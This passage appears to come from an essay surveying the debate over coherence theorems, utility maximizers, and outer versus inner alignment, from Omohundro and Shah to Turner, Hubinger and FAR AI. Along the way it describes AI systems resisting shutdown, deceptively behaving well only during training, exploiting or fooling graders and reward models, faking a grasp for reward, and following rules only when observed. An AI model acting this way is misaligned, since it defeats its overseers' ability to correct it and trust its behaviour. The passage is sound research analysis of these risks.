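After ten rounds, the agent has an apple and no coins. If it had refused every trade, it would have the same apple and all its coins. Its trades are a dominated strategy, meaning that some available alternative is better in a respect the agent cares about and worse in none. No utility function fits its preferences, because the apple would have to score higher than the pear, the pear higher than the quince, and the quince higher than the apple.

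Such a cycle can come from a rule that looks sensible at every step. Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022) describes a dean in 1955 with three job contracts on his desk. The dean takes a $20 bribe from a candidate to replace a full professorship at $5,000 with an assistant professorship at $6,000. If the third contract is an associate professorship at $5,500, and the candidate goes by rank when salaries are no more than $500 apart and by pay otherwise, he will then pay to move from assistant to associate professor and pay again to return to the full professorship he started with.

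### Why capable agents were expected to look like maximizers

Omohundro (2008), in *The basic AI drives*, applied this reasoning to machines that improve themselves. He argued that a machine with inconsistent preferences wastes resources, so it has an incentive to remove the inconsistencies, and that a machine with none acts as an expected-utility maximizer. He expected almost any such machine to protect its utility function from modification and its measurements of utility from corruption. He also expected such machines to protect themselves from harm, acquire resources, and use them efficiently. His opening example was a chess-playing robot, which he thought would be dangerous unless designed very carefully. Like the diamond maximizer, the robot has a reason to stop anyone switching it off. Extra computing power might also help it win more games, so it has a reason to seek resources.

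Yudkowsky relied more on the mathematics. In *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017), he pointed to a family of theorems that start from different assumptions and arrive at expected utility or probability, which he took as evidence that these describe good decision-making in general. He also argued that people should expect a machine much smarter than they are to look coherent to them, because it could find and correct any mistake they could find. In *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, Bales lays out the resulting argument that artificial general intelligences will behave as if they maximize expected utility. If the argument worked, people could predict something important about these machines before anyone had built one.

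*AI prediction case study 5* objects to Omohundro's argument that even if a theorem shows that an agent will lose assets, it doesn't follow that the agent will be driven to become a maximizer. According to AI Impacts, the agent would also have to detect the inconsistency, face a large enough risk of loss to make fixing it a priority, and be able to alter its own preferences. It would also have to see the loss as a reason to change. The fruit trader might instead conclude that losing three coins is good, because it consists of three good trades. An agent that is never offered circular trades has little reason to change.

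### Shah's construction

In 2018 Rohin Shah, then a doctoral student at Berkeley, raised a more basic objection. It rests on Dewey's earlier point that every agent maximizes some utility function, such as the function U(h, a) that equals 1 if the agent would take action a after history h and 0 otherwise.

Suppose a robot whose motors are controlled by a random number generator twitches, stays still, and twitches again. A utility function that gives 1 point for each action matching what the robot does would score this sequence 3 and any other sequence of three actions 2 or less. The robot therefore perfectly maximizes this function, although it has no aims. If the robot's life can vary in length, the function must also give no points after the first departure from what the robot would do. Otherwise, the robot could lose 1 point by making a different first move that let it survive for ten steps,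 then gain 9 afterwards.

Shah used the construction to challenge the argument that coherence makes an agent dangerous. If even this robot counts as a maximizer, being one can't by itself make an agent dangerous. The fruit trader's behavior is also rational for an agent that wants exactly that series of trades. Grace (2021) explains in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* that someone who pays to fly to Paris and then pays to fly home hasn't been cheated by the airline, because they wanted the trip. A money pump reveals a mistake only if we already know that the agent cares about where it ends up and not about how it got there.

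Shah made a similar point about errors in a utility function. Suppose a function gives 1 to acceptable histories and 0 to the rest, and someone accidentally gives 1 to a history in which a person stubs a toe. The function is slightly wrong, but maximizing it wouldn't be catastrophic. The Friendly AI writers had in mind functions that are wrong about a broad concept, such as happiness, and that reward an agent for producing ever more of it. Such functions are a small, special class, and the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem gives no reason to expect them.

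Shah also asked readers to imagine a universe where an AI can predict everything with certainty. Most of the axioms concern probabilities, so they hardly matter there, and for an agent that can always compare two outcomes the theorem implies little more than that its preferences are transitive. It would be strange if transitivity alone showed that the AI would take over the world. He didn't conclude that AI is safe. He thought people would probably build goal-directed systems, but that this claim needed its own evidence about what people want and how they train machines.

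### Outcomes, odds and usefulness

One reply is to require that utility depend only on outcomes, which rules out utility functions like the twitching robot's. *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem* (johnswentworth, 2024) assumes that the current state and the agent's action fully determine the next state, and that utility depends only on the state at some final time.

This restriction gives the theory some content. Suppose an agent can reach either exit of a building from wherever it starts, and it leaves by exit A when it starts on the north stairs and by exit B when it starts on the south stairs. A utility function over histories can explain this, but one that depends only on where the agent ends up can explain it only if it ranks the two exits equally. Under the restriction, then, if we see an agent go out of its way to reach A from the north, we can predict that it will choose A from the south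 as well.

The restriction still allows many different preferences. The fruit trader ends a round with an apple and 27 coins when it could have had an apple and 30. That is optimal for an agent that dislikes coins, so calling it a mistake assumes that the agent wants money. Shah responded to the general proposal by asking why an AI would care only about states of the world. A good reason would itself provide most of the basis for predicting goal-directed behavior.

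Training is the most plausible reason to expect some goal-directed behavior from a capable AI. Developers who use reinforcement learning often score results, so a strategy that goes in circles scores lower than one that doesn't. A trading agent rewarded for its final balance would soon learn to refuse the fruit trader's three swaps, and training would be unlikely to give it a preference for that exact sequence of trades. This is a good argument, but it depends on facts about training that aren't in any coherence theorem, and it is weaker where developers also reward how a system acts.

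Alex Turner tried to show that functions like the twitching robot's are unusual, using a model in which rewards are drawn at random. Suppose an agent can turn left to reach one final room or right to reach two, and each room's reward is drawn independently from the same distribution. The best room is on the right two times out of three, so most reward functions favor the direction that keeps more options open. Twitching can still be optimal, but only for a minority of functions. Turner acknowledged that people don't choose reward functions at random but thought the result was still informative.

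Another defense relies on whether a utility function is useful for predicting a system, rather than whether one exists. On this account, a system is goal-directed if treating it as a maximizer is the best way to predict it. People predict a strong chess program better by asking which move would win than by working through its code. For the twitching robot, "it twitches again" is a much shorter theory than a model of the universe and a utility function. Shah replied that the usefulness of treating a system as a maximizer may only reflect what the observer doesn't know. His relatives often talk about their laptops as if they had goals, but that is no reason to think the laptops are dangerous.

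### Grace's reply: a pressure toward goals

Katja Grace, who wrote the AI Impacts page, accepted that coherence is compatible with any behavior but argued that it can still be a reason to expect some behaviors if it changes how likely they are. She also distinguished an agent's behavior from the preferences that produce it. An observer can always invent a utility function that fits the behavior, but the agent may still be incoherent by its own standards.

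Her example is an assistant program that buys someone a gym membership for $5 a week. It upgrades to a $7 plan with morning classes, then accepts a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evenings. The user now pays $6 for what is, in effect, the original membership. If the program has separate preferences for gym access, a better membership and saving money, and weighs them differently in each comparison, it has a reason to change, even though an observer could say that it wanted exactly this sequence of purchases.

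Grace thought that becoming more coherent would usually change an agent's goals only slightly and make them clearer. An agent that is indifferent between a red ball and any number of blue balls from ten to fifteen will more likely settle on a rate of twelve than acquire an unrelated desire. It will also waste less, so it will push the world more consistently in the direction it already favored. The pressure to become coherent can come from the agent, from its makers, or from competition with more coherent agents. For instance, if a user thinks a red ball is worth at most $13 and their AI keeps paying $15 for one, the user has a reason to correct it.

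That reply partly answers Shah's objection, but Grace didn't claim to know how strong the pressure toward coherence is. Humans are under the same pressure and still aren't coherent. In the Allais paradox, many people prefer $1 million for certain to a lottery with a 10% chance of $5 million, an 89% chance of $1 million and a 1% chance of nothing. The same people often prefer a 10% chance of $5 million to an 11% chance of $1 million. In both choices, the riskier option replaces an 11% chance of $1 million with a 10% chance of $5 million and a 1% chance of nothing. Within each choice, the other 89% is the same for both options, so by the independence axiom it shouldn't matter. Grace noted that humans still have such inconsistencies after hundreds of thousands of years, though an AI that can edit itself might remove them faster.

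### Thornley and incomplete preferences

In 2023 the philosopher Elliott Thornley argued that none of the results alignment writers had called coherence theorems proves the premise that non-maximizers must pursue dominated strategies. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem doesn't involve dominated strategies. Dutch book arguments do show that an agent can lose money for certain, but only because of its beliefs. An agent that thinks there is a 60% chance of rain and a 60% chance of no rain will pay 60 cents for a ticket that pays a dollar if it rains and 60 cents for one that pays a dollar if it doesn't, so it is sure to lose 20 cents. The complete class theorem, from statistics, does show that undominated strategies maximize expected utility, but it assumes complete and transitive preferences.

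An agent can have incomplete preferences even though it always has to do something. Thornley distinguishes two ways to have no preference between options. If you are indifferent between two pots that each contain $10, adding a dollar to one will make you prefer it. But if you can't rank a Fabergé egg and your long-lost wedding album, adding a dollar to the egg probably won't make you prefer the egg. Thornley calls this a preferential gap. An agent with such gaps violates completeness, so no utility function can represent its preferences.

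There is a money pump for this case as well. An agent that has the egg plus a dollar may swap them for the album, since it has no preference between the two options. It may then swap the album for the egg without the dollar, again because it has no preference. It now has only the egg, although it could have kept the dollar too.

Thornley's solution is for the agent never to choose anything it likes less than an option it has already turned down. After giving up the egg plus a dollar, the agent refuses the egg alone and keeps the album, so it never ends up with something worse than it could have had.

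He also proved that the rule never makes the agent act against its preferences, provided that its strict preferences are transitive, it knows which trades are coming, and it can predict its own later choices. Suppose the agent prefers B to C, and it gave up A to choose between them later. The rule could force it to take C only if it also prefers A to B. By transitivity, it would then prefer A to C as well. Both later options would be worse than A, so an agent that foresaw this choice wouldn't have given up A.

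John Wentworth had suggested a simpler rule, that the agent trade only for something it strictly prefers, which also blocks this money pump. But if the agent starts with the egg and can swap it for the album, then swap the album for the egg plus a dollar, it would refuse the first trade and miss the dollar.

Shah, one of Thornley's critics, thought the dispute was partly about words, because every theorem has assumptions. He and Thornley agreed that an agent can be represented as an expected-utility maximizer if it has complete and transitive preferences and avoids dominated strategies. Other critics thought completeness was a reasonable assumption and asked for an example of a powerful, useful system without complete preferences. Defenders of incompleteness suggested a system for which ranking every pair of options takes too much computation, one that learns incomplete preferences from people,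 and one that does nothing in unfamiliar situations.

Gustafsson, who argues in his book that all four axioms are requirements of rationality, objected to the rule. He holds that rational choice depends only on the options still available. When the agent has the album and can swap it for the egg, the egg plus a dollar is no longer available, so the agent has no reason to consider it. Thornley replied that an AI might follow his rule even if it is irrational, so the prediction about AI needs a different premise. He added that most people do let past options affect their choices. He seems right about this, since whether an AI will follow a rule depends on its design and training, not on the correct theory of rationality. Gustafsson's arguments for transitivity, independence and continuity all assume completeness, so they don't apply to an agent with incomplete preferences.

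A more practical worry is that the agent's behavior could come to look more and more like a maximizer's. Once it turns down the egg plus a dollar, it will act as if it prefers the album to the egg alone, and each such refusal fills another gap in its apparent preferences. Thornley accepted this but noted that the process might take a very long time, or never finish, because the agent would have to turn down a suitable option for every pair it can't rank.

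### Competence within a domain

The theorems are correct, according to an argument from 2026, but they don't support what people infer from them. People had reasoned that a useful AI can't be exploitable, so it must maximize a utility function, and so it will have no firm rules, care about the whole future, and always seek more resources. But a utility function can depend on actions as well as results, and it can cover only part of the world. For example, a trading program's utility function could assign 1 to making the trade a pure profit-maximizer would make if that trade is legal, 1 to making no trade if it isn't, and 0 to anything else. A program that perfectly maximizes this function trades as well as the profit-maximizer whenever the profit-maximizer's trade is legal, and never breaks the law to earn more.

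Chess programs show that an agent can be far better than any human in a domain without having preferences about anything outside it. They choose only among legal moves and don't try to break into an opponent's computer. On this argument, the important question is whether limited agents are harder to train or less competitive than agents that care about the whole world. One possible way to build a limited agent is to train a ruthless trading system, then train a second system to imitate it except where it breaks the rules. This would cost roughly twice as much and wouldn't help if the first system were already dangerous.

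Critics had been questioning the chess comparison for several years by then. Programmers give a chess program a complete imaginary world, the board and its rules, but nobody knows how to do the same for a task such as running a company. An agent with general abilities has to build its own model of the world, and in that model resources and survival will be useful for many purposes. In principle, even a chess program could learn to affect things outside the game. One critic imagined a program that learns to search very widely early in the game, which fills up the computer's memory. The operating system shuts down other programs to make room, and the chess program then has more memory and wins more often. It would learn to do this without representing other programs at all.

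Training also poses a problem for the 2026 argument. A trading firm can measure profit every day, but a court may take years to decide whether a trade was legal, so developers get much faster feedback on results than on conduct. Developers may also be unable to tell whether a very capable system is breaking rules such as "don't deceive us". And if AI systems take over the development of their successors, they might discard any limits that they don't regard as part of their real goals. These problems suggest that a limited agent may cost more and that competition may discourage companies from paying for one, though they don't prove that such an agent is impossible.

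### Representing, computing and robustness

The dispute involves three claims. The weakest is that an agent can be represented as a maximizer. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem directly supports this for any agent that satisfies its axioms, and money pumps give some reason to satisfy them, though the case for the completeness axiom is weak. Researchers can test how close existing systems come to satisfying the axioms by measuring the preferences of language models. Carlsmith's *On expected utility* discusses this modest claim as the view that a person who isn't making silly mistakes should act "as if" they were maximizing.

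The theorem doesn't support the stronger claim that the agent actually computes an argmax over its options. Suppose one chess machine searches through possible moves, and another has a table listing the move that the first would make in every position. They play identically, so the same utility function represents both, but only the first searches. The difference matters when new options appear. If someone gives both machines a way to delete the opponent's program, the first might discover that this wins games, while the second has no entry for it.

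The strongest claim, that the agent's goal must be robust, also requires a vast plan space and errors in the utility function, and coherence theorems establish neither. In the genie stories, the machine's choices follow from its utility function, whereas the theorems start with the agent's choices and derive a function that fits them. Suppose an assistant always shuts down when its operator asks. Any function that represents its behavior has to rank shutting down at least as high as the alternatives in those situations, without the assistant having searched for loopholes.

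That reassurance covers only choices the assistant would actually make. If engineers copied the function into a new machine that searched for the highest-scoring plan among options the assistant had never faced, the errors would matter again, and the function's quality on those options would depend on how well it had been specified. The same would be true if training produced a system that chose by searching on a learned objective, as inner alignment researchers worry it might. The theorems therefore bear only on the first of the four steps in the case for robust objectives, that a capable AI will act as a maximizer. They support that step only if the AI already satisfies the axioms.

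## The objection that the requirement comes from the model, 2019 to 2026

People who train neural networks write a loss function, not a utility function. In 2019, researchers applied the old demand for a robust objective to the loss function, asking for one that would be safe to optimize. Critics then began to ask whether alignment needs such an objective at all, or whether the need arises only because people picture an AI as an agent that maximizes a score.

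### From utility functions to loss functions

Evan Hubinger and four co-authors introduced the terms outer and inner alignment in a 2019 paper on learned optimization. Hubinger explained the idea in a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP. Training uses gradient descent to search for weights that give a low loss. The network it finds might itself search through possible plans and choose among them by some criterion. The paper called such a network a mesa-optimizer and its criterion a mesa-objective, with "mesa" meant as the opposite of "meta". Inner alignment means matching the mesa-objective to the loss function, while outer alignment concerns the loss function itself.

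In Hubinger's example, developers train a network on small mazes that have a green arrow at the exit, and they reward it for getting there. They then put it in larger mazes with the arrow at a random spot in the middle. The network may get lost, find the exit, or navigate skillfully to the arrow and stop there. Going to the arrow and going to the exit earn the same reward in every training maze, so developers can't tell the two aims apart by watching the network during training. Which one it learns depends on the kinds of network that gradient descent tends to find. Hubinger was most worried about a network that has the arrow as its goal and has learned that it is in training. It would go to the exit for as long as developers could still modify it.

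Inner alignment was a new problem, but outer alignment repeated the Friendly AI writers' requirement of a robust objective, with trained models in place of plans. Turner's *Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem into two extremely hard problems* (2022) collects several definitions of outer alignment. In Hubinger's, an objective is outer aligned if every model that is optimal for it, given perfect optimization and unlimited data, is aligned.

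Turner also quoted Paul Christiano's description of a two-step alignment strategy, in which developers first find an objective that captures what people want, ideally exactly, and then build a system that has internalized this objective and optimizes for nothing else. Christiano later told Turner that the reward only has to track what people want in the situations the agent can reach, closely enough that the agent can't predict where the two differ. This requirement is weaker, but a very capable agent would be good at predicting those differences.

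Hubinger himself came to regret part of the terminology. He wrote that its biggest mistake was to assume that developers would first look for an aligned loss function and then try to train a model to optimize it.

### Two early doubts

In 2019 the engineer K. Eric Drexler, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, questioned whether advanced AI would be a single agent. He argued that developers could get superhuman abilities from a large collection of AI services that each do a bounded task, and that such a collection is not equivalent to an agent maximizing one utility function. Stronger optimization needn't give a service broader goals. If developers score a translation service on accuracy, speed and use of computing power, optimizing it harder makes it do the same job with less time and computing power. Drexler's account fits a translation service better than a system meant to run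 a company for ten years.

In 2020, Richard Ngo argued that the objective function is developers' most powerful tool for shaping an AI's motivations, but only because samples drawn from it shape the AI during training. He concluded that people should worry less about what the extreme optima of their objective functions look like.

The arithmetic of training supports him. In the simplest kind of reinforcement learning, each action changes the network like this:

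change in weights = step size × reward received × gradient of log P(action taken)

Suppose developers train a cleaning robot for 10,000 episodes with a reward function that mistakenly gives a million points for covering the camera with a picture of a clean room. If the robot never covers its camera during training, those points never affect the weight updates. A flawless reward function that gave the same rewards in those episodes would produce exactly the same weights, given the same random numbers. An argmax agent, which would choose its actions by maximizing the flawed function itself, would cover its camera at once.

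Ngo's point has limits. If the robot covers its camera even once, it gets an enormous update that makes it more likely to do so again. Some programs, such as chess programs, also use a score to search while they act, and the extreme values of that score matter a great deal. But if developers use rewards only to train a network, the reward function has to be correct for what happens in training, which is far less than everything that could happen.

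### The evaluation-child and the value-child

Turner developed these doubts into a direct argument against the requirement in a series of essays in 2022. The first, written with Garrett Baker, is about designs in which an actor proposes plans and a grader evaluates them. If the grader estimates how many diamonds a plan would produce, and training makes the actor care only about high grades, then the actor doesn't care about diamonds. It will look for any plan that gets a high grade, including plans that fool the grader. Turner calls such an agent a grader-optimizer.

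The essay illustrates the idea with a mother whose son has been misbehaving at school. She can make him an evaluation-child, who cares about doing whatever she would rate as working hard and behaving well, or a value-child, who cares about working hard and behaving well.

At first the two children act alike. Then the evaluation-child, who chooses plans by consulting his mental model of his mother, gets a little smarter. His mother has a crush on the gym teacher, so his model of her gives slightly higher ratings to plans that put him near the teacher, and he begins to work a bit less and spend more time around the gym. Once he is far more intelligent than his mother, he studies how his model of her produces its ratings. He may find that it normally returns 8 or 9 but returns ten million if he scribbles certain symbols on a blackboard and tilts his head 63 degrees to the left, so he does that.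 The value-child may be just as intelligent, but he has no reason to scribble the symbols because doing so wouldn't make him work any harder.

Unlike the reward maximizer that seizes a switch, the evaluation-child never touches his mother or tampers with any device. Dewey's observation-utility maximizer avoided tampering by scoring each future with the utility function it already had. Turner thinks such an agent still has a problem if it searches for whatever plan that function scores highest, because the search also finds plans the function overrates.

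Turner's criticism concerns only what a trained agent aims at. He doesn't object to developers grading an agent during training, for example by rewarding it each time it touches a diamond, or to agents making plans. Someone who thinks of five ways to spend the day with his brother and picks the one that sounds most fun is not a grader-optimizer, because he wants to have fun. He would be one if his only goal were to find the plan he would rate as the most fun.

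### Diamonds, strawberries and argmax

Turner regards argmax over all plans as an extreme case of the optimizer's curse. The set of all possible action sequences includes plans that would fool whoever or whatever scores them, so considering more plans can do harm, whereas in everyday life you can always ignore an extra plan. Suppose the score comes from a group of brilliant people who spend 5,000 years working out how many diamonds a plan will make. Turner expects that some sequence of actions would impair their minds and get them to write down a huge number. If the score is instead a formula that counts diamonds a hundred years from now, the agent might make diamonds that exist only briefly around that date. The developers could give a very low score to any plan that looks suspicious, but they would need a test for suspiciousness that works on every plan.

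Turner inferred that having an actor search for plans that a grader scores highly makes alignment much harder, whatever the goal. If alignment were hard mainly because human values are complicated, simple goals should be easier to score. But he concluded that a superintelligent actor searching real-world plans would exploit the grader for every simple goal he considered, including making diamonds, petting dogs, planting flowers and moving a single strawberry. Yudkowsky had used the diamond problem to show that alignment is hard even for simple goals, whereas Turner used the same failures to argue that people shouldn't build agents that work this way.

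A reader gave a counterexample in which the score is 1 for sitting on a particular chair and chewing gum in one exactly specified way, and 0 for every other plan. An argmax agent would do this safely. Turner accepted the counterexample and narrowed his claim. He now claimed only that nobody knows how to design a real-world argmax agent whose chosen plan does what people wanted and is one they couldn't have specified themselves. The exception doesn't help much, since people want a superintelligent planner for the plans they couldn't write.

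Turner's inference from the strawberry is reasonable but incomplete. The failures all involve the same design, but they also involve an extremely capable agent acting in the real world, which could be the cause. To show that the design is the cause, he needs another design for which making diamonds is easier. In 2022 he had only his speculative story of a network trained to approach diamonds. He granted that repeated failures to find a safe objective don't indicate whether it is easy or hard to shape a network's aims through training.

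### The chisel and the statue

Turner's main positive claim was that a loss function is like a chisel, which shapes a statue without having to look like it. *Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem into two extremely hard problems* gives the example of teaching a dog to stand on its hind legs. The trainer first gives the dog a treat for lifting its front paws off the ground. A dog that maximized paw-lifting would be useless, but the treat is only a step toward getting the dog to stand, so it makes no sense to ask whether "lifted paws" would be safe to optimize without limit.

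This changes which errors in the reward matter. On the older view, developers need a correct score for any plan a superintelligence could think of, including its design for a high-tech factory. Turner pointed out that an AI that intelligent could secretly switch off its own learning if it didn't want to change, or set its own loss if it did, so the developers' score would make no difference at that stage. He therefore recommended concentrating on the early and middle parts of training, when people can still supervise the system. He made an exception for tasks like chess, where developers can reward wins because the whole board is visible and the rules define winning exactly.

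He also pointed to humans, whose brains have circuits that produce reward and drive learning. People don't act to get as much reward as possible from those circuits. Turner's example is a soldier who throws himself on a grenade to save his friends. Past rewards helped form the soldier's loyalty, but he isn't pursuing reward when he acts on it. A 1986 medical report describes a 48-year-old woman who did pursue it. Doctors had implanted an electrode in her brain to relieve chronic pain, and she discovered that it also gave her erotic sensations. She spent whole days pressing the button, neglected her family and her hygiene, and developed an open sore on the finger she used to adjust the current.

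Human reward would be a terrible objective to maximize, yet learning from it has given many people values that others can live with. Turner pointed out that, in the vocabulary of 2019, those values are inner alignment failures. If every known case of human-compatible values came about this way, it seems odd to treat preventing such failures as a condition of success. He guessed that this was about one bit of evidence against the outer and inner framework, enough to turn even odds into two to one. That modest figure seems about right, because people all have the same kind of brain and nearly all grow up among other people, so they are not independent tests, and some of them turn out cruel.

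Hubinger's response to Turner narrowed the dispute. They discussed an AI whose developers reward it when they see it reach a gold coin at the end of a maze. The developers watch through one-way glass, so replacing the glass with a convincing video screen would fool them. The rewards also don't distinguish gold coins from other metal disks. Turner said that neither flaw matters if the AI ends up wanting gold coins. Hubinger agreed that, strictly speaking, the reward doesn't have to withstand every trick. But he expected that developers would in practice need more training examples to rule out an AI that wants silver coins, and possibly to discourage deception. On this view, the reward needs to be right in enough cases to produce the intended aim, though nobody knows how many that is.

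### Values that needn't be perfect

Turner still had to explain why small mistakes in an agent's values wouldn't be as disastrous as small mistakes in a grader. He answered that values are influences on decisions, which he called shards, each active in certain situations. Someone who likes candy might have thousands of small habits, such as grabbing candy when it is in view, planning to get some when hungry, and salivating at the word. If you removed the salivating, the person would still like candy. None of these habits is a score for the person to maximize, so there is no highest-scoring plan that could exploit an error in it.

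An agent with such values can also avoid the situations in which they fail. Turner imagined a kind man who becomes violent whenever he enters a particular vacation home. If the man knows this and starts out somewhere else, he will stay away and try to get rid of the problem.

In the same way, an agent that wants diamonds can avoid lines of thought that would lead it astray. Turner sketched a program for such an agent, which starts with a plan to do nothing and repeatedly generates five possible changes, adopting the first one that it predicts will lead to more diamonds. The agent could imagine a superintelligence designed to persuade it of something false, but it has no reason to, because it can predict that this would not produce diamonds.

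Turner admitted that the value-child could still make terrible mistakes. He agreed with one reader that the child might learn some popular neuroscience, ask a friend to operate on his brain to make him more hardworking, and die. But he claimed that, unlike the evaluation-child, the value-child doesn't go looking for such mistakes.

### Byrnes and Shah reply

Steven Byrnes, a researcher who studies brain-like AI, thought Turner's real target was a simple grader that is never updated, doesn't account for how sketchy a plan is, and is applied to an enormous search space. A grader could also consist of a billion remembered patterns, each with its own grade, and deleting a few of them would do as little harm as deleting a candy habit.

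Byrnes also argued that Turner had hidden the conflict instead of removing it. Suppose a programmer wants diamonds and trains an AI to want them too, but the AI's concept of diamond differs slightly from the programmer's. The AI finds what it considers a brilliant new way to make diamonds, but the programmer considers it a loophole. Removing the grader replaces the gap between the programmer's concept and the grader's with one between the programmer's concept and the AI's. That gap is easy to overlook in Turner's account because the account leaves out the programmer.

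After the two men talked, Turner decided that unclear writing had caused much of the disagreement. He revised the first essay to say that an agent is a grader-optimizer only when the grader's output is the main or only thing it optimizes. The revision answers the point about pattern-based graders but does not address the programmer's problem.

Rohin Shah, by then at DeepMind, pressed the same problem further. He argued that any useful AI, however it works inside, has to choose its plans very selectively, so something has to ensure that the selection favors good plans. The danger with an evaluation-child is that it tricks the evaluator, and the danger with a value-child is that the mother instills the wrong value. Shah imagined an "almost-value-child" who values challenging work, enrolls in harder and harder courses, and gets worse and worse grades. He thought that a perfect overseer and an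 exactly instilled goal were equally unrealistic, and that Turner had compared a flawed version of one plan with a successful version of the other.

Turner replied that an AI's values don't have to be exactly right, and Shah agreed that losing one small habit wouldn't matter. Shah was worried about a different kind of error. If the developers once mistake a picture of diamonds for real diamonds and reward the AI for it, the AI may start to favor plans that produce pictures of diamonds. If they reward it for thinking "this will make pretty, transparent rocks", it might later fill the universe with clear quartz. In both cases the AI really holds the mistaken value and uses all its intelligence to pursue it.

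They also disagreed about whether it is safer to consider only a few plans. Turner had stressed that people compare two or three options, not billions. Shah replied that this doesn't make people safe, because something has to generate those two or three. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose one possible plan in a million would fool an agent's values, and the agent adopts any such plan it thinks of. An argmax agent considers every plan, so it picks a bad one on its first decision. An agent that considers five random plans for each decision has only about a 0.5% chance of meeting a bad one in a thousand decisions. But capable planners learn to propose the kinds of plan that their values favor, not random ones. If that raises the share of bad proposals to one in a hundred, the agent has about a 5% chance of meeting one on each decision and is almost certain to do so within a thousand.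 Turner's self-aware agent would have to keep that share low by steering its own thinking, and he had no worked-out account of how it would do this reliably.

Shah thought a good enough grader could help both kinds of agent. It could look at all the reasoning behind a plan instead of judging the finished plan in isolation. It could also reject any plan that made the AI much smarter without improving the grader to match. An agent with its own values would need similar caution before changing itself, and Shah suspected several people would destroy themselves if they could edit their own brains.

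Shah therefore saw little practical difference between the two approaches. He would still work on stronger oversight and on understanding networks' internals, since these help developers instill a goal directly. Turner thought it would be astonishing if a different theory of motivation left the best research plan unchanged. Shah seems right that training doesn't get easier when developers stop trying to make the AI care about a grader's evaluations. But Turner's distinction matters, because developers who only grade training episodes face a finite number of them, whereas a grader-optimizer can submit any plan it can think of to its grader.

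### Graders that fail during training

*AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), by researchers at the safety nonprofit FAR AI, argues that a grader can also fail when the agent has no goal involving it. Most proposals for aligning a powerful system use other AI models as helpers, for instance to judge its answers. If training pushes the system toward whatever the helper rates highly, the system will tend to learn to exploit the helper's mistakes. FAR AI gave rough, subjective ratings of this risk.

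| How the helper is used | Main system's ability to exploit it | Incentive to exploit it | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| A reward model trained on human feedback | Medium | High | High |
| AI assistance for human judges, such as debate | Medium | High | High |
| Imitation of examples | Medium | Low | Low to medium |
| Testing or inspecting the finished system | Low | Medium | Low to medium |

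FAR AI's best evidence came from Go. Its researchers trained an opponent to beat the Go program KataGo, using less than 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo. The opponent won 97% of its games against a superhuman version of the program. A later opponent won 76% even when KataGo searched 10 million positions per move, although about 2,000 are enough to make it strongly superhuman. Go should favor the defender, since KataGo is built solely to withstand an opponent.

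This supports Turner on one point. He was about 95% confident that nobody would train a grader secure against an equally intelligent actor, and he thought even a somewhat smarter grader would probably fail. But it also creates a problem for his alternative. FAR AI pointed out that the adversary may just be gradient descent, which can play that role without any intent to deceive. In one well-known case, people rewarded a simulated robot for grasping an object, and it learned to look as if it were grasping one. The humans' mistakes entered training as samples, which Ngo and Turner said are what shapes a network. The reward may not have to be right about every possible plan, but it does have to be right about the behavior that occurs in training, and more capable systems produce stranger behavior there.

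Some methods create less such pressure. A system that imitates examples gains nothing by fooling a judge, but FAR AI expected imitation to reach only about human ability. FAR AI also estimated a 20% chance that researchers would solve the vulnerability before AI transforms the world, a 45% chance that they would solve it later, and a 35% chance that they never would. It was most interested in methods that work even when the helpers are flawed. This approach differs from Turner's proposal, but both give up on a grader that nobody can exploit.

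### Would maximizers win anyway?

Others reply that people could build an AI that doesn't maximize anything, but that it would lose to one that does. They argue that an agent that searches more plans finds better ones, so it will beat agents that search fewer, and companies will build it. Some game-playing programs already use this kind of search. In a common design, one network predicts what will happen, another suggests actions, and a third estimates how good the result would be. The program searches through possible futures and acts to reach the one with the highest estimate. If the third network overrates some situations, the search will tend to find them. One defender of this view couldn't think of any realistic design that exceeds human performance without this kind of search.

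Two LessWrong writers discussed this design using the example of an AI that wants diamonds but whose concept of diamond also covers a cheap imitation, which they called a "Liemond". The skeptic saw no reason for the AI to look for Liemonds. Training had rewarded it for making real diamonds, so it had learned to study geology rather than to probe its own concepts for weaknesses. The defender answered that training removes only the loopholes that exist during training. If a new kind of Liemond becomes possible after deployment, an agent good at finding cheap ways to make diamonds will come across it and consider it an excellent idea.

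Turner instead argued that argmax wastes effort. An agent that considers every plan has to search for the plans most likely to fool it and defend itself against them. He quoted Yudkowsky's remark that someone building a toaster doesn't heat the toast with one part and cool it with a tiny refrigerator. An agent with limited time would do better to leave dangerous regions out of its search. This is a good objection to literal argmax, but competitors only need to search more, not consider every plan.

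Competition also supports the maximizer model less than its defenders suggest. A trading agent that fools itself into thinking it is rich will lose money to one that doesn't, so competition should remove agents that exploit their own scores. But it favors agents that succeed at gaining money and influence, and these could include one like Turner's value-child or one that cares about nothing its makers care about. The competition argument is therefore a reason to expect capable, persistent agents, but not to expect that their makers must give them a perfect objective. It also offers no reassurance about what those agents will want.

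Ruthlessness also has disadvantages. People prefer to deal with partners who follow rules, such as not lying, even when breaking them would be to the partner's advantage. An agent known to pursue its goal by any means may find it harder to get others to cooperate. But an agent can get most of the benefit of cooperation by following the rules only when others can see.

### What each side would have to show

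About ten years after Bostrom's *Superintelligence* came out, a reader who had once found its case convincing traced much of the fear of AI to a time when people could hardly imagine general intelligence as anything but a utility maximizer. Bostrom had imagined programmers giving an AI a formal criterion for a correct solution, which the AI might satisfy in a monstrous way. People now ask language models for code in ordinary English and mostly get what they meant. The reader still thought AI might be dangerous, but saw less reason to be nearly certain of disaster.

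Defenders answered that the old arguments were never about such models. They said that a hand-written opponent in a video game is also an AI, but nobody treats its harmlessness as evidence about machines that can reshape the world. They argued that AI companies are trying to build something that would fit the maximizer model closely, even if today's products don't. Others who worried about AI were willing to drop the maximizer model, arguing that an AI with open-ended goals and more competence than people would be dangerous even if its preferences weren't coherent.

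By 2025, MIRI had come to agree with Turner that a loss function is not the goal of the network it trains. But Turner hoped that developers could learn to shape a network's values without a perfect objective, while MIRI expected them to build a powerful system with a bad goal. In work from 2026, the fragility theorems of Cross and colleagues support the worried side, but only for optimizers of unlimited power. The argument about the law-abiding trading program supports the critics. Neither establishes which kind of system training will produce.

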